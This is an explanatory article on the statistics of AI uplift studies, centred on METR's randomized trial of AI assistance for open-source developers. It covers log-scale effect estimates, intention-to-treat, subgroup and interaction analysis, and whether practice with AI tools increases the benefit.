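# Dose-response and heterogeneity in studies of how much AI assistance helps people

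## What an uplift study measures

An uplift study measures how much better or worse people perform a task with access to AI than without it. Researchers have run such studies on programmers, consultants, office workers and people new to laboratory work. Employers and economists use the results to see how much more work people get done with AI, while AI developers and governments want to know whether a model would help somebody do serious harm and whether it speeds up AI research.

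Uplift is the change in performance that AI access causes, and it can be negative. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists other uses of the term: the UK AI Safety Institute meant help to bad actors with harmful tasks, while OpenAI has used it for changes from one model version to the next, with no human in the comparison.

Many uplift studies are randomized controlled trials (RCTs), which randomly assign people or tasks to AI or no AI, so that any difference between the groups is due to either the AI or chance. Comparing people who chose to use AI with people who didn't is cheaper to run, but those who chose it may already have been faster workers.

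### METR's early-2025 trial

The best-known RCT of AI help for programmers is *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. The trial recruited 16 developers who maintain large public software projects. On average, they had worked on their project for five years, and the projects averaged over a million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks that needed doing, such as fixing bugs or adding features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. After the forecasts, a simulated coin flip determined whether AI was allowed on each task.

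Developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. All developers reported their own hours, including time spent on changes reviewers requested.

Some earlier field studies counted lines of code or pull requests (proposed changes to a project). AI can inflate both without anyone getting more done, because it writes wordier code or because people split the work into smaller pieces. Fixing the task before random assignment avoids most of this problem.

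Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The developers had forecast that AI would reduce the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had reduced it by 20%. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a 39% reduction and machine-learning researchers 38%. The developers' predicted times correlated at about 0.6 with the actual ones, so they knew which tasks were long, but they got the direction of AI's effect wrong. This is a good reason to distrust surveys that ask people how much AI speeds them up.

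This result applies to the tools of February to June 2025, not to current ones. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) estimated that tasks took 18% less time with AI among returning developers (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less among new recruits (15% less to 9% more). METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved, because many developers declined to take part, or withheld certain tasks, to avoid working without AI. The 2025 trial is still a useful worked example because METR published the whole calculation.

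### From completion times to a percentage

The simplest estimate divides the average time with AI by the average time without. On METR's data that gives 34% longer, a good deal more than the headline. Chance had dealt the AI-allowed group slightly harder tasks: developers had forecast an average of 116 minutes for them without AI, against 106 minutes for the others. To correct for this, Becker and colleagues fitted a regression, a formula that predicts one quantity from several others:

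log(T) = a + b·AI + d·log(F) + e

T is the time a task took. AI equals 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise. F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, which stands in for difficulty, and e is the variation the formula doesn't explain. The forecast is a safe control because developers gave it before the coin flip, so the assignment cannot have influenced it.

Logarithms suit a question about percentages because they turn multiplication into addition. A tool that makes every task take a fifth longer adds 12 minutes to a one-hour task and two hours to a ten-hour task, but it adds the same amount to the logarithm of each time. The percentage change is exp(b) − 1. The published figures imply that b was about 0.174, and exp(0.174) is 1.19, so tasks took 19% longer.

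That last step assumes that the unexplained scatter in the times is the same with and without AI. If AI made most tasks slightly faster but caused a few to take days, the regression could show a saving even though total hours rose. METR's alternative estimators all indicated a slowdown, so this probably didn't happen in its study.

The confidence interval shows how far chance could have moved the estimate. If METR had repeated the trial many times with new tasks, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would have contained the true effect. The interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below b to 1.96 above it, with both ends converted to percentages. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance variation in b, was roughly 0.079. The interval narrowly excludes zero. It was somewhat wider when the researchers resampled whole developers as well as tasks, to account for there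 being only 16 developers.

A percentage reduction in time also differs from a percentage increase in speed. A task that takes 50% less time is done twice as fast, a speed-up of 100%. The developers' forecast of 24% less time means working 1.32 times as fast.

Studies that record success or failure need other measures. Suppose that 40 of 100 people complete a laboratory procedure without AI and 60 of 100 complete it with AI. The risk ratio is the probability of success with AI divided by the probability without it, or 60%/40% = 1.5. ("Risk" here means the probability of any outcome, good or bad.) The odds ratio divides the odds of success instead, meaning successes per failure, so it is (60/40)/(40/60) = 2.25. Reading that as "more than twice as likely" badly overstates the effect. The two ratios are close when success is rare. If 4 in 100 people succeed with AI and 2 in 100 without it, the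 risk ratio is 2 and the odds ratio is 2.04. Both ratios can make a difference of two people in a hundred seem large, so it helps to have the raw counts as well.

### Being allowed AI and using it

METR flipped a coin to decide whether a developer could use AI on a task, so the 19% figure measures the effect of being allowed to use AI, whether or not the developer used it. Statisticians call this an intention-to-treat effect. Screen recordings showed that developers never prompted a model in about 16% of the recorded tasks where AI was allowed, and that they used AI in 3 of the 54 recorded tasks where METR had forbidden it.

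Both kinds of slippage make the groups more alike, which shrinks the measured effect whether it is positive or negative. A standard correction divides the effect by the difference in usage. Developers prompted AI on about 84% of AI-allowed tasks and about 6% of the others, a gap of 78 percentage points. Dividing the measured effect of 0.174 by 0.78 gives 0.22, or roughly 25% longer on the tasks where permission decided whether the developer used AI. This figure is rough because it assumes that permission affected times only through prompting, but developers also had AI autocomplete running on most AI-allowed tasks, which the usage count from the recordings leaves out.

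Dropping the tasks where developers chose not to use AI and comparing the rest with the no-AI group would be a mistake. Developers presumably skipped AI where they expected it to be useless, so the remaining tasks would no longer be comparable to those randomly assigned to the no-AI group.

### Who gains, and three kinds of dose

An average effect can hide heterogeneity, meaning real variation in the size of the effect between people or tasks. Three quarters of METR's developers appear slower with AI and the rest faster, but each developer's estimate is based on only about 15 tasks, so the estimates would vary even if AI affected everyone identically.

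An effect modifier is a trait fixed before the study, such as years of experience, with which the size of the effect varies. To test one, Becker and colleagues extended their formula with a trait X (1 if the developer has it, 0 if not) and with the product of X and AI access:

log(T) = a + b₁·AI + b₂·X + b₃·(AI × X) + d·log(F) + e

The effect of AI is exp(b₁) − 1 for developers without the trait and exp(b₁ + b₃) − 1 for those with it. The coefficient b₂ measures only how much quicker or slower people with the trait are in general. A subgroup claim depends on the interaction coefficient, b₃, which measures the difference in AI's effect between the two subgroups.

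Dose-response is a pattern in which the effect increases or decreases as the cause increases. Researchers in a drug trial choose the dose, which is measured in milligrams, but in studies of AI "dose" can mean any of three different quantities.

When people attribute a disappointing result to beginners, they usually mean that participants had too little practice with the tool before the task. Prior practice is a possible effect modifier because it was fixed before the study began. But people choose how much to practise, so those with 500 hours may also differ from those with five in skill or in the kind of work they do.

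Usage intensity is how much a person uses AI during the study, measured in prompts, hours, tokens (the word fragments models read and write) or the share of output written by AI. It is a post-treatment variable, meaning that it is measured after participants are assigned to a group and that the assignment may have changed it. A developer who is stuck prompts the model repeatedly, so heavy use can accompany slow work even when each prompt helps.

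Model strength is the easiest dose for researchers to randomize. Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, gave over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers either no AI or one of 13 language models. Time per task was about 8% lower for each year later a model was released, and 6.3% lower for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train it. The analysis codes the no-AI group as month zero, so part of the yearly reduction may come from having any model at all. The response also depended on the outcome measured, since the graded quality of people's work did not improve with stronger models, although the quality of the models' unaided output did.

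A newer example is METR's pilot *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), which randomly assigned participants to work with Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, both Anthropic models. Everyone had eight hours to make the same model-training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This result compares two doses of AI and doesn't show how either group would have done without AI.

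### Speed uplift and value uplift

Speed uplift is how much faster a person does a given set of tasks with AI, and value uplift is how much more valuable their total work becomes. The two differ because people change what they do once some tasks take less time.

METR (2026) gives a simple example in a short note on task substitution. An engineer spends an eight-hour day writing four documents and four pull requests, at an hour each. AI halves the time for a pull request but doesn't speed up documents. The engineer still spends four hours on each kind of task, and now produces four documents and eight pull requests. The old day's work would take six hours with AI instead of eight, an uplift of 33%. The new day's work takes eight hours with AI and would have taken twelve without it, an uplift of 50%. Value uplift is between the two. If the value of a day's work is the square root of the product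 of the two counts, documents and pull requests, value uplift is 41%.

The range widens quickly as the tool improves. When pull requests used to take five hours each and AI makes them five times faster, the same three measures come to 67%, 200% and 124%. The ordering depends on people dividing their time sensibly and correctly judging where AI helps them. METR's trial is a reason to doubt that they judge this correctly.

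As expected, people report larger gains in speed than in value. In METR's (2026) survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, the median respondent reported a threefold gain in speed, while the medians on three questions about value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. These are self-estimates from a convenience sample, and the 2025 trial had found that people overestimated AI's effect on their time by about 40 percentage points. That trial measured speed on tasks the developers had already picked, so it could not measure the value of projects that people would attempt only with AI.

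### Why risk assessment needs more than an average

An average effect is often enough for an employer, because the gains and losses of many workers add up. Somebody assessing the danger of a model needs to know whether some users, on some tasks, gain enough to do something they could not do before. Suppose a hypothetical test scores plans for a dangerous procedure from 0 to 100, plans above 80 would probably work, and novices without AI score about 40. A model that adds 5 points to every novice's score leaves them all well below 80. A model that adds 50 points for one novice in ten and nothing for the rest has the same average effect, but a tenth of its users now have a plan that would probably work. A model that raises everyone from 40 to 70 has a much larger average effect but still leaves everyone below 80.

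Part of the remedy is to compare the proportion of people in each group who pass the threshold. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, set out criteria for judging whether a model helps non-experts plan attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Their uplift calculation, however, still compares average scores between groups. They use what people can already do with public tools such as a search engine as the baseline, and they want the threshold for a material effect set before the data come in. One criterion is reliability, meaning that the model's help leads to success across users with a given frequency. They also reached different verdicts for different kinds of weapon, which a single pooled figure would have hidden.

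The choice of participants is harder to fix. Risk assessors worry about rare, determined people, and volunteers paid by the hour may not resemble them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, warns that incentives may change performance dramatically. It also asks reports to make clear which effects a study has the statistical power to detect. Power falls quickly when a study looks at particular kinds of user. In a subgroup with a quarter of METR's 246 tasks, the same 19% slowdown would have an interval from roughly 13% faster to 62% slower.

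## Why subgroup findings are so often noise

After a study reports an average effect, people split the data to see who gained most, and nearly every split shows some difference. A subgroup contains fewer observations than the whole study, so its estimate varies more by chance, and a comparison of two subgroups combines the chance variation of both. A trial just large enough to measure an average effect is usually far too small to show who benefits more.

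### Significant in one group but not in the other

An estimate is statistically significant at the 5% level when it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, so its 95% confidence interval excludes zero. Its p-value is then below 0.05. The p-value is the probability of getting an estimate at least as far from zero as the one observed if there were no true effect.

Suppose METR's 246 tasks from early 2025 had split evenly between familiar and unfamiliar work, and that with AI the familiar tasks took 30% longer and the unfamiliar ones 9% longer. The interval for familiar work would run from 4% to 62% longer, which excludes zero. The interval for unfamiliar work would run from 12% shorter to 36% longer, which includes zero. Many people would conclude that AI slows developers only on familiar work.

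That conclusion is about the difference between the halves, so it requires testing b₃, the interaction coefficient in METR's regression, where X is 1 for familiar tasks and 0 for the rest. b₃ is log(1.30) − log(1.09) = 0.176, and its standard error, explained below, is 0.158. The difference is 1.1 standard errors from zero (p = 0.27). If AI slowed every task by 19%, each half would reach significance in about 34% of trials, and exactly one of the two would do so in about 45%.

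Even a large difference between two p-values is weak evidence that the underlying effects differ. In *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052*, Gelman (2019) compares two identical experiments, one with p = 0.2, which most researchers would ignore, and the other with p = 0.005, which they would call strong evidence. The estimates are 1.28 and 2.81 standard errors from zero, so they are 1.53 standard errors apart. But the difference between two independent estimates has a standard error √2 times as large as that of each estimate, so the difference is only 1.08 times its own standard error.

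METR's follow-up study estimated that AI saved returning developers 18% of their time and new recruits 4%. Chance alone would typically produce a gap about this large, so it is weak evidence that the returning developers had learned to use AI better. On the log scale, the two effects differ by 0.158. METR's published intervals imply standard errors of about 0.144 and 0.063 for the two effects, which give the difference a standard error of 0.157.

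The same mistake can hide a difference. The 19% slowdown in early 2025 was statistically significant, and the later 18% saving among returning developers was not. But if the two estimates are independent, they differ by about 2.3 standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the change. Selection problems in the follow-up could still explain it.

### The smallest difference METR could have detected

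The standard error of METR's average effect was about 0.079 on the log scale. If an analyst split the tasks into two equal subgroups, each subgroup's estimate would have a standard error √2 times as large, about 0.112. The squares of these standard errors add, so the difference between the two estimates would have a standard error of √(0.112² + 0.112²) = 0.158, twice that of the average effect.

Power is the probability that a study will find a significant result when the true effect has a given size. For 80% power, the usual target, the true effect must be 2.8 standard errors from zero: 1.96 to reach the significance threshold, plus 0.84 so that four in five estimates land beyond it. For the two halves of METR's data, that is 2.8 × 0.158 = 0.442 on the log scale, so AI's effect on completion time would have to differ between the halves by a factor of exp(0.442) = 1.56. With the average still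 at 19% longer, tasks might take 48% longer in one half and 5% less time in the other. The test would almost always miss a smaller difference, such as 25% longer against 13% longer.

These figures assume equal halves, the same balance of AI and no-AI tasks in each, equally variable completion times, and tasks that vary independently. They are optimistic for traits of people rather than tasks. For example, seven of METR's 16 developers had used the Cursor editor before and nine hadn't. If AI's effect varies between developers for other reasons, a few unusual people can create a difference between those groups, and more tasks from the same people won't fix this.

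The one developer reported to have over 50 hours of practice with Cursor appeared to take 25% less time on tasks with AI. For a single developer with about 15 tasks, the standard error is roughly 0.32, so the interval around that estimate would run from 60% less time to 40% more.

Three quarters of METR's developers appeared slower with AI. If AI had slowed all of them by exactly 19%, about 71% would have appeared slower and the rest faster. There would also have been roughly a 70% chance that at least one of the 16 seemed to save 25% or more of their time. The spread is therefore weak evidence that AI helped some developers and hindered others.

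### Why an interaction may need sixteen times the sample

In *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), Gelman derives a rule of thumb for planning studies. Suppose N people take part in a study, half with AI and half without, and the standard deviation of scores within each group is σ. The average of n scores has a standard error of σ/√n.

The main effect, meaning the average effect across everyone, is the difference between two averages of N/2 people each. Its standard error is √(2σ²/N + 2σ²/N) = 2σ/√N. If the people are split into two equal subgroups, such as junior and senior, the interaction is the difference between the effects in the two subgroups. It involves four averages of N/4 people each, so its standard error is √(4 × 4σ²/N) = 4σ/√N, twice that of the main effect.

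If the interaction is also half the size of the main effect, its ratio of effect to standard error is a quarter as large. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so raising that ratio to match the main effect's takes 4² = 16 times as many people.

Only the first half of this argument is pure arithmetic, since the second half assumes how much effects vary. Gelman's default case is an effect of 15 points in one group and 25 in the other, which gives a main effect of 20 and an interaction of 10. If the effects were 10 and 30, the interaction would equal the main effect, and detecting it would take four times the sample needed for the main effect. If they were 0 and 40, it would take no more people than the main effect does. A trial therefore needs far fewer people to detect that AI helps only one group than to detect that it helps one group somewhat more than the other.

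A study with 80% power for its main effect has only 10% power for an interaction half that size. With so little power, only an overestimate can reach significance, and in Gelman's simulation the significant estimates average more than three times the true value. A published subgroup difference from a study of ordinary size is therefore likely to be too large even when it is real.

Data Colada, a blog on research methods in behavioural science, gives a similar example. Suppose a first study with 100 people had 80% power to find an effect, and a second study tests whether some trait weakens it. If the trait removes 70% of the effect, the second study needs 800 people for the same power. The blog suggests that many published interactions "worked" mainly because researchers tried different splits of the data until one passed, and because many researchers treated a significant effect in only one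 group as proof that the groups differed.

### Twenty traits and twelve star signs

A significance test at the 5% level has a one-in-twenty chance of a false positive when there is no real effect. Across 20 independent tests of this kind, the chance of at least one false positive is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). An analyst can easily run 20 tests on a dataset that records age, seniority, programming language, task length and hours of practice, especially if they can also choose the cutoff between long and short tasks.

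In the first version of their METR paper, Becker and colleagues considered 20 factors that might have contributed to the slowdown. They found evidence for five, evidence against six, and unclear or no evidence for nine. (The revised version has 21 factors, with ten in the last group.) The five were developers' over-optimism about AI, their familiarity with the code, the size and complexity of the projects, unreliable AI output, and AI's lack of unwritten knowledge about each project. The six included outdated models and cheating on the no-AI tasks.

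The 64% figure doesn't apply directly to this list, because Becker and colleagues also drew on interviews, surveys and screen recordings. Of the five supported factors, only familiarity depends much on comparing subgroups. Developers rated their prior exposure to each kind of task from 1 to 5, and the slowdown looked larger on tasks rated 4 or 5. But the researchers collected these ratings only for the later half of the tasks, and chose a cutoff that made the two groups roughly equal in size. With about 123 tasks, the standard error of the difference is around 0.22, so the comparison has 80% power only if the two effects differ by a factor of nearly 1.9. The researchers call this evidence moderate and warn that they are "not powered for statistically significant multiple comparisons". Their list is best read as hypotheses for a larger trial.

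*Randomised trial of intravenous streptokinase, oral aspirin, both, or neither* (ISIS-2 Collaborative Group, 1988) studied 17,187 people with suspected heart attacks. Half received aspirin for a month and half received a placebo. Within five weeks, 9.4% of the aspirin group had died of vascular causes, compared with 11.8% of the placebo group. This 23% reduction in the odds of vascular death was very unlikely to be due to chance.

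The researchers also sorted the patients by star sign to show how subgroup analysis can mislead. Aspirin appeared to raise the odds of death by 9% among people born under Gemini or Libra and to cut them by 28% among everyone else. An ordinary interaction test on these figures gives a p-value below 0.01, so the test alone would not have shown that the difference was spurious. That p-value is valid only if someone chose the two signs before seeing the results, but there are 66 ways to pick two signs out of twelve, and the researchers could look at all of them.

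In an earlier trial, ISIS-1, the heart drug atenolol significantly reduced deaths in the first two days only among Leos, according to *Three examples, one hypothetical and two real, of apparent "interactions"*, a table from the cancer trialists' group EBCTCG. Over the first week, the only star sign with a significant benefit was Scorpio.

Subgroups based on plausible traits can differ by chance as much as subgroups based on star signs, which nobody believes matter. In ISIS-2, aspirin also appeared to do nothing for people with diabetes or for those who had already had a heart attack, and its effect varied about as much across these groups as across star signs. The result for people with a previous heart attack would have seemed credible if aspirin had not clearly reduced further heart attacks in such patients. An explanation of why juniors gain more from AI is similarly easy to believe, but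 its plausibility doesn't make the estimate more precise.

### Ratios and differences can disagree

Whether an interaction exists can depend on how the analyst measures the effect. Suppose AI cuts the time for every task by a quarter. A senior developer's one-hour task then takes 45 minutes, and a junior's two-hour task takes 90. The percentage saving is the same, so METR's regression, which uses logarithms, would show no interaction. But the junior saves 30 minutes and the senior saves 15, so a regression in minutes would show one.

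For success rates the ranking can even reverse, as in this invented example:

| Group | Success without AI | Success with AI | Difference | Risk ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 10% | 20% | 10 points | 2.0 | 2.25 |
| Experts | 50% | 70% | 20 points | 1.4 | 2.33 |

Experts gain more when the gain is measured as a difference, novices gain more when it is measured as a risk ratio, and the two groups gain about equally when it is measured as an odds ratio. The disagreement is not a statistical error. If two groups perform differently without AI and AI has any effect on them, the difference and the risk ratio cannot both be the same in the two groups.

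*Instrument for the Credibility of Effect Modification Analyses (ICEMAN)* (Schandelmaier, Briel and colleagues, 2020) describes a diabetes-prevention trial in which a lifestyle programme had a consistent relative effect across risk groups but a much greater absolute effect in people at high risk. Estimating how many more people could complete a dangerous procedure with AI requires the absolute effect, which is the difference in success rates, multiplied by the number of people in each group. A study should specify the relative or absolute scale before the data come in, because choosing it later gives the analyst one more chance to find an interaction.

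### Pre-specification and credibility criteria

Researchers can reduce false alarms by publishing, before the trial, which traits they will test, what cutoffs they will use and which group they expect to gain more. The expected direction matters because a wrong prediction is evidence against the theory behind it. In one trial of two drugs for septic shock, researchers predicted that vasopressin would do relatively better in more severe cases, but it appeared to do relatively better in milder ones. Although they had specified the subgroup in advance, the result gave little reason to prefer vasopressin for milder cases.

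Pre-specifying subgroups doesn't add power, and a protocol that names 30 traits does little to reduce the problem of multiple tests. Analysts can correct for the number of tests by requiring a smaller p-value for each one. With 20 tests, the Bonferroni correction, which is the simplest, lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 0.0025, which makes real interactions even harder to detect.

ICEMAN is a checklist for judging subgroup claims in medicine. *Development of the Instrument to assess the Credibility of Effect Modification Analyses* (2020) describes how 36 candidate criteria from the literature became five questions for a single randomized trial. Did the researchers correctly predict the direction of the difference between subgroups? Does earlier evidence support it? Does an interaction test make chance an unlikely explanation? Did they test only a few traits, or account for the number tested?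 If the trait is continuous, like age, did they avoid arbitrary cutoffs?

The answers lead to a credibility rating, from very low (below about 25% confidence that the difference is real) to high (above 75%). For the two lowest ratings, Schandelmaier and colleagues advise using the overall effect for every subgroup. The star-sign result does reasonably well on the interaction test but fails on direction and prior evidence. METR's familiarity result does well on prior evidence, because other studies had found smaller gains for more experienced workers, but worse on the number of comparisons and the dividing line.

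ICEMAN has had little validation. The panel disagreed about the p-value thresholds before compromising on 0.05, 0.01 and 0.005. Schandelmaier and colleagues had not yet measured how well different raters agree, and they could not check whether high ratings predict replication because researchers so rarely try to replicate subgroup findings. ICEMAN also applies only to claims that an effect differs between groups, so claims that it is the same across groups need other criteria.

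### Partial pooling and machine learning

The ISIS-2 researchers thought that the best estimate of aspirin's effect on Geminis was its effect on everybody. Partial pooling is a less drastic version of the same idea. A hierarchical model assumes that the true effects in different groups vary around a common average, and it pulls each group's estimate towards that average:

pooled estimate = average + w × (group's own estimate − average), with w = τ²/(τ² + s²)

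Here s is the standard error of the group's estimate, and τ is the standard deviation of the true effects. A noisy estimate gets a small weight w and moves most of the way to the average.

The METR developer who seemed to save 25% had an estimated effect of −0.288 on the log scale, compared with a trial average of 0.174, and s was 0.32. If τ is 0.15, w is 0.18 and the pooled estimate is 0.091, so the best guess is that AI made this developer's tasks take about 10% longer. If τ is 0.30, w rises to 0.47 and the best guess is that AI saved about 4%.

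The right amount of pooling depends on τ, the standard deviation of true effects across people, which a study of 16 developers cannot estimate precisely. Pooling also pulls the estimate for the rare person who really is different toward the average. That is reasonable when an employer wants the smallest typical error, but less so when an assessor is looking for the few users who gain most.

Machine-learning methods such as causal forests, developed by Stefan Wager and Susan Athey, search many traits at once for differences in the effect of AI. A causal forest averages many decision trees, each of which repeatedly divides people by the traits where the estimated effects differ most. Each tree uses one part of the data to choose the divisions and another to estimate the effects, so a fluke that prompted a division doesn't also inflate the estimate.

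Victor Chernozhukov and co-authors proposed a procedure that works with any prediction method. The analyst trains a model on half the participants to predict who will gain most, sorts the other half by predicted gain, and compares the measured effects of AI near the top and bottom of that ranking. Since the result depends on the split, the analyst repeats the procedure with many different splits and reports the median.

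Sample splitting protects against false discoveries but leaves less data for each analysis. METR's trial would have about 123 tasks left for checking, the same number that gave so little power for the familiarity comparison. These methods suit company experiments with thousands of workers, though even there they can find only differences associated with recorded traits.

### Should analysts stop looking?

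Some subgroup differences are real, and reporting only the average hides them. CRASH-2 tested tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, in injured patients. The drug cut the risk of death from bleeding by 32% when patients received it within an hour of injury and by 21% between one and three hours. After three hours it seemed to raise the risk by 44%, so doctors following the average result would have given late patients a drug that may have harmed them. The interaction p-value was below 0.0001, a published protocol had fixed the time bands, and the effect worsened steadily with delay.

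In *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, Gelman objects to searching for statistically significant interactions in studies that can barely measure the main effect. But he doesn't want researchers to ignore interactions or assume that they are zero. Researchers can still report every interaction they planned to examine, with its interval, without drawing firm conclusions about the uncertain ones.

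This matters most when a missed difference would be dangerous. ISIS-2 warned that a lack of evidence of benefit in one subgroup is poor evidence that there is no benefit, and the same holds for harmful uplift. If the two halves of METR's tasks had shown the same slowdown, the 95% interval for the ratio of the two effects would still have run from 0.73 to 1.36. A safety assessor told only that there was "no significant difference between groups" would not know that the effect could have been a third larger in one group than in the other.

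## Practice with AI tools

Many programmers attributed the 19% slowdown in METR's 2025 trial to inexperience with AI tools. The developers were experts in their own projects, but most were new to the Cursor editor. If people gain from AI only after enough practice, tool experience is an effect modifier, and the slowdown applies mostly to learners. METR's data are relevant to this question, though very few people in the trial had practised much.

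### Experience with Cursor in METR's trial

Before the trial, 93% of the developers had used tools like ChatGPT, most of them for tens to hundreds of hours, but only 44% had used Cursor. METR gave them basic live training, checked that they could get Cursor to edit their own project and undo its changes, and gave them feedback during the study.

Becker and colleagues grouped the tasks by how many hours of Cursor experience the developer had when doing them. This count included the hours developers remembered from before the trial and the hours they spent on AI-allowed tasks during it. Across the first 50 hours, the slowdown did not shrink with experience. The only developer with more than 50 hours was the one who appeared to save about 25% of their time. Becker and colleagues thought it plausible that Cursor has a high skill ceiling, so people who use it a great deal eventually get faster.

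After the paper appeared online, a second developer told METR that they had misreported their experience and had used Cursor for over 100 hours before the study. AI had slowed this developer down. According to a footnote in the revised paper, adding this developer's tasks to the group above 50 hours changes the group's estimate from roughly 25% less time with AI to roughly no change. If the two developers counted equally in the new estimate, the second would have taken about a third longer with AI. The chart in the paper still shows the original estimate.

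The new estimate of zero is hardly more reliable than the old one. The two developers did about 30 tasks between them, which gives a standard error of roughly 0.23 on the log scale and an interval from 36% less time to 56% more. That range includes the original 25% saving and the trial's overall 19% slowdown.

The flat stretch below 50 hours is also weaker evidence than it seems, because it mostly compares different developers and can't show much about whether any one of them improved. Developers completed an average of 8.5 AI-allowed tasks at about two hours each, so a typical participant gained less than 20 hours of experience during the trial. Most of those in the 30-to-50-hour range had probably used Cursor before they joined.

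Becker and colleagues also found that AI slowed people who had used Cursor before about as much as it slowed first-time users, and that earlier experience with GitHub Copilot or web chatbots made no visible difference. With so few tasks, though, they could have missed a real difference.

The researchers also dropped each developer's earliest AI-allowed tasks, up to the first eight, and the slowdown stayed about the same. If developers had been struggling with the basics, their later tasks should have gone better. But the average developer had only 8.5 such tasks, so dropping eight leaves just the last tasks of the developers who did the most. The paper lists poor use of AI tools among the factors whose effect is unclear, which seems right.

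### The case for a long learning curve

Emmett Shear, who co-founded the streaming site Twitch, made the objection most forcefully, arguing that these tools have a long, steep learning curve and that METR's way of dividing up the developers ignored it. Fifty hours is little more than a working week. If it takes months to learn which tasks to hand over, how to describe them and what to check afterwards, there is no reason to expect improvement between the tenth hour and the fiftieth.

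Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI tools, made a similar case. He noted how many of the developers were new to Cursor, and suggested that people slow down while they learn to fit AI into an established way of working. He also pointed to the developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor use, but the correction has since undermined that evidence.

A reader of Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter suggested another reason why practice during the trial might not have helped. Using AI well partly means preparing the project for it, for example by writing standing instructions for the model. This takes time at first and helps with many later tasks, so developers who were timing each task had little reason to do it. If so, hours spent with the tool are a poor measure of how much work somebody has put into making it useful.

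Nate Rush, one of the paper's authors, replied to Willison that some earlier studies had found gains among developers with similar or less experience with their tools. Inexperience therefore doesn't explain why METR's result differs from theirs. METR's developers might still have gained with more practice. Rush accepted this, saying that people may pick up some skills only after hundreds of hours and that the trial doesn't address those skills.

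Another reply is that few people expected a long learning curve before the result came out. METR told the expert forecasters that only 25% of the developers had used Cursor, an underestimate, and they still predicted large time savings. Rush recalled that outside reviewers had worried only about whether developers could write good prompts, and that people thought Cursor was easy to pick up for anyone used to VS Code, the editor it is based on. This is better evidence of what people expected than of how long the learning curve is, since the forecasters were wrong about the main effect and could have been wrong about this too.

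In the discussion of Zvi's post, someone who had advised METR on the paper's statistics said that 14 of the 16 developers rated themselves average or better as Cursor users by the end of the study. These ratings deserve little weight, because the same developers wrongly thought AI had sped them up. The adviser argued more convincingly that developers could always choose not to use AI, so a skilled user should at worst break even. Knowing when not to use AI is therefore part of the skill, and the developers apparently hadn't learned it.

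Some of the disagreement came from the word "steep". One commenter pointed out that some people used it to mean that users improve quickly, while Shear meant that improving is hard, like cycling up a steep hill. METR's results count against the theory if users improve quickly, because some gain should then be visible by 30 to 50 hours. If users improve slowly, the theory predicts no gain in the first 50 hours, and METR's trial cannot test that because only two participants had gone beyond 50 hours.

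### Learning, survival and skill decline

If a much larger trial found that AI helps people more when they have used it for longer, practice could be the cause. People may learn to write better prompts, notice errors sooner and pick more suitable tasks.

The same rise in benefit with experience would appear if nobody learned anything but people who got little from the tool stopped using it. Of METR's 16 developers, 11 (69%) kept using Cursor after the study. A survey of Cursor users a year later would leave out the other five. If AI had helped those five least, the remaining users would look as though they had improved.

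The third possibility is that people get worse at working without AI. A developer who takes 60 minutes on a task with or without AI gets no uplift. If a year of heavy AI use leaves the assisted time at 60 minutes but raises the unaided time to 75, a trial would find that AI saves 20%. The saving is real in that the developer would now need 15 more minutes without AI, but the developer gets no more done than before. Becker and colleagues give this as one possible explanation for the gain they first saw above 50 hours. Rush said that this makes it hard to choose the right baseline, because developers with a lot of AI experience might also be worse programmers without it.

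The three explanations make different predictions about individual people:

| Explanation | Same person's work with AI | Same person's work without AI | Who is left among long-term users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | Improves | Unchanged | Everyone |
| Survival | Unchanged | Unchanged | People the tool suits |
| Skill decline | Unchanged | Gets worse | Everyone |

To find out whether people get better at using AI with practice, researchers need to test the same people several times, with and without AI, and to keep testing those who stop using it. They should use the same model throughout, so that improvements in the model aren't mistaken for improvements in users' skill. They should also include people who keep working without AI, because people get better at a job with time. Even then, the people who practise most may be those who would have improved fastest anyway. Randomly assigning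 training would remove that problem.

METR's follow-up study meets only the first of these conditions, and only partly. The ten original developers who returned appeared to save time with AI instead of losing it. They had more practice by then, but also much better tools, including agents that carry out whole tasks by themselves. The follow-up also did not give developers a fixed set of tasks to repeat without AI, so it cannot show whether their unaided work had changed. One participant compared working the old way to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber, which could mean that the developer had lost some skill, or only that they found the work more annoying.

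### Experienced users in Anthropic's data

*Learning curves*, an Economic Index report by Anthropic (2026), is the largest recent comparison of new and experienced users. It covers conversations with Claude during one week in February 2026 and counts users as experienced if they had signed up at least six months earlier. Claude judged whether each conversation succeeded, and experienced users' conversations succeeded about 5 percentage points more often than new users' did.

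Experienced users might simply have brought tasks that Claude does well. The analysts checked this by comparing people within narrow kinds of request, such as valuing a particular company, and the gap fell to about 3 points. When they also adjusted for the model, the country and whether the conversation was for work, study or personal use, the gap was about 4 points.

These adjustments may remove some of the learning that the report is meant to measure, since choosing suitable tasks and models is part of using AI well. They also don't account for differences that Anthropic didn't record. Early adopters may be more technical than people who signed up last month, and may have described their problems more clearly from their first day.

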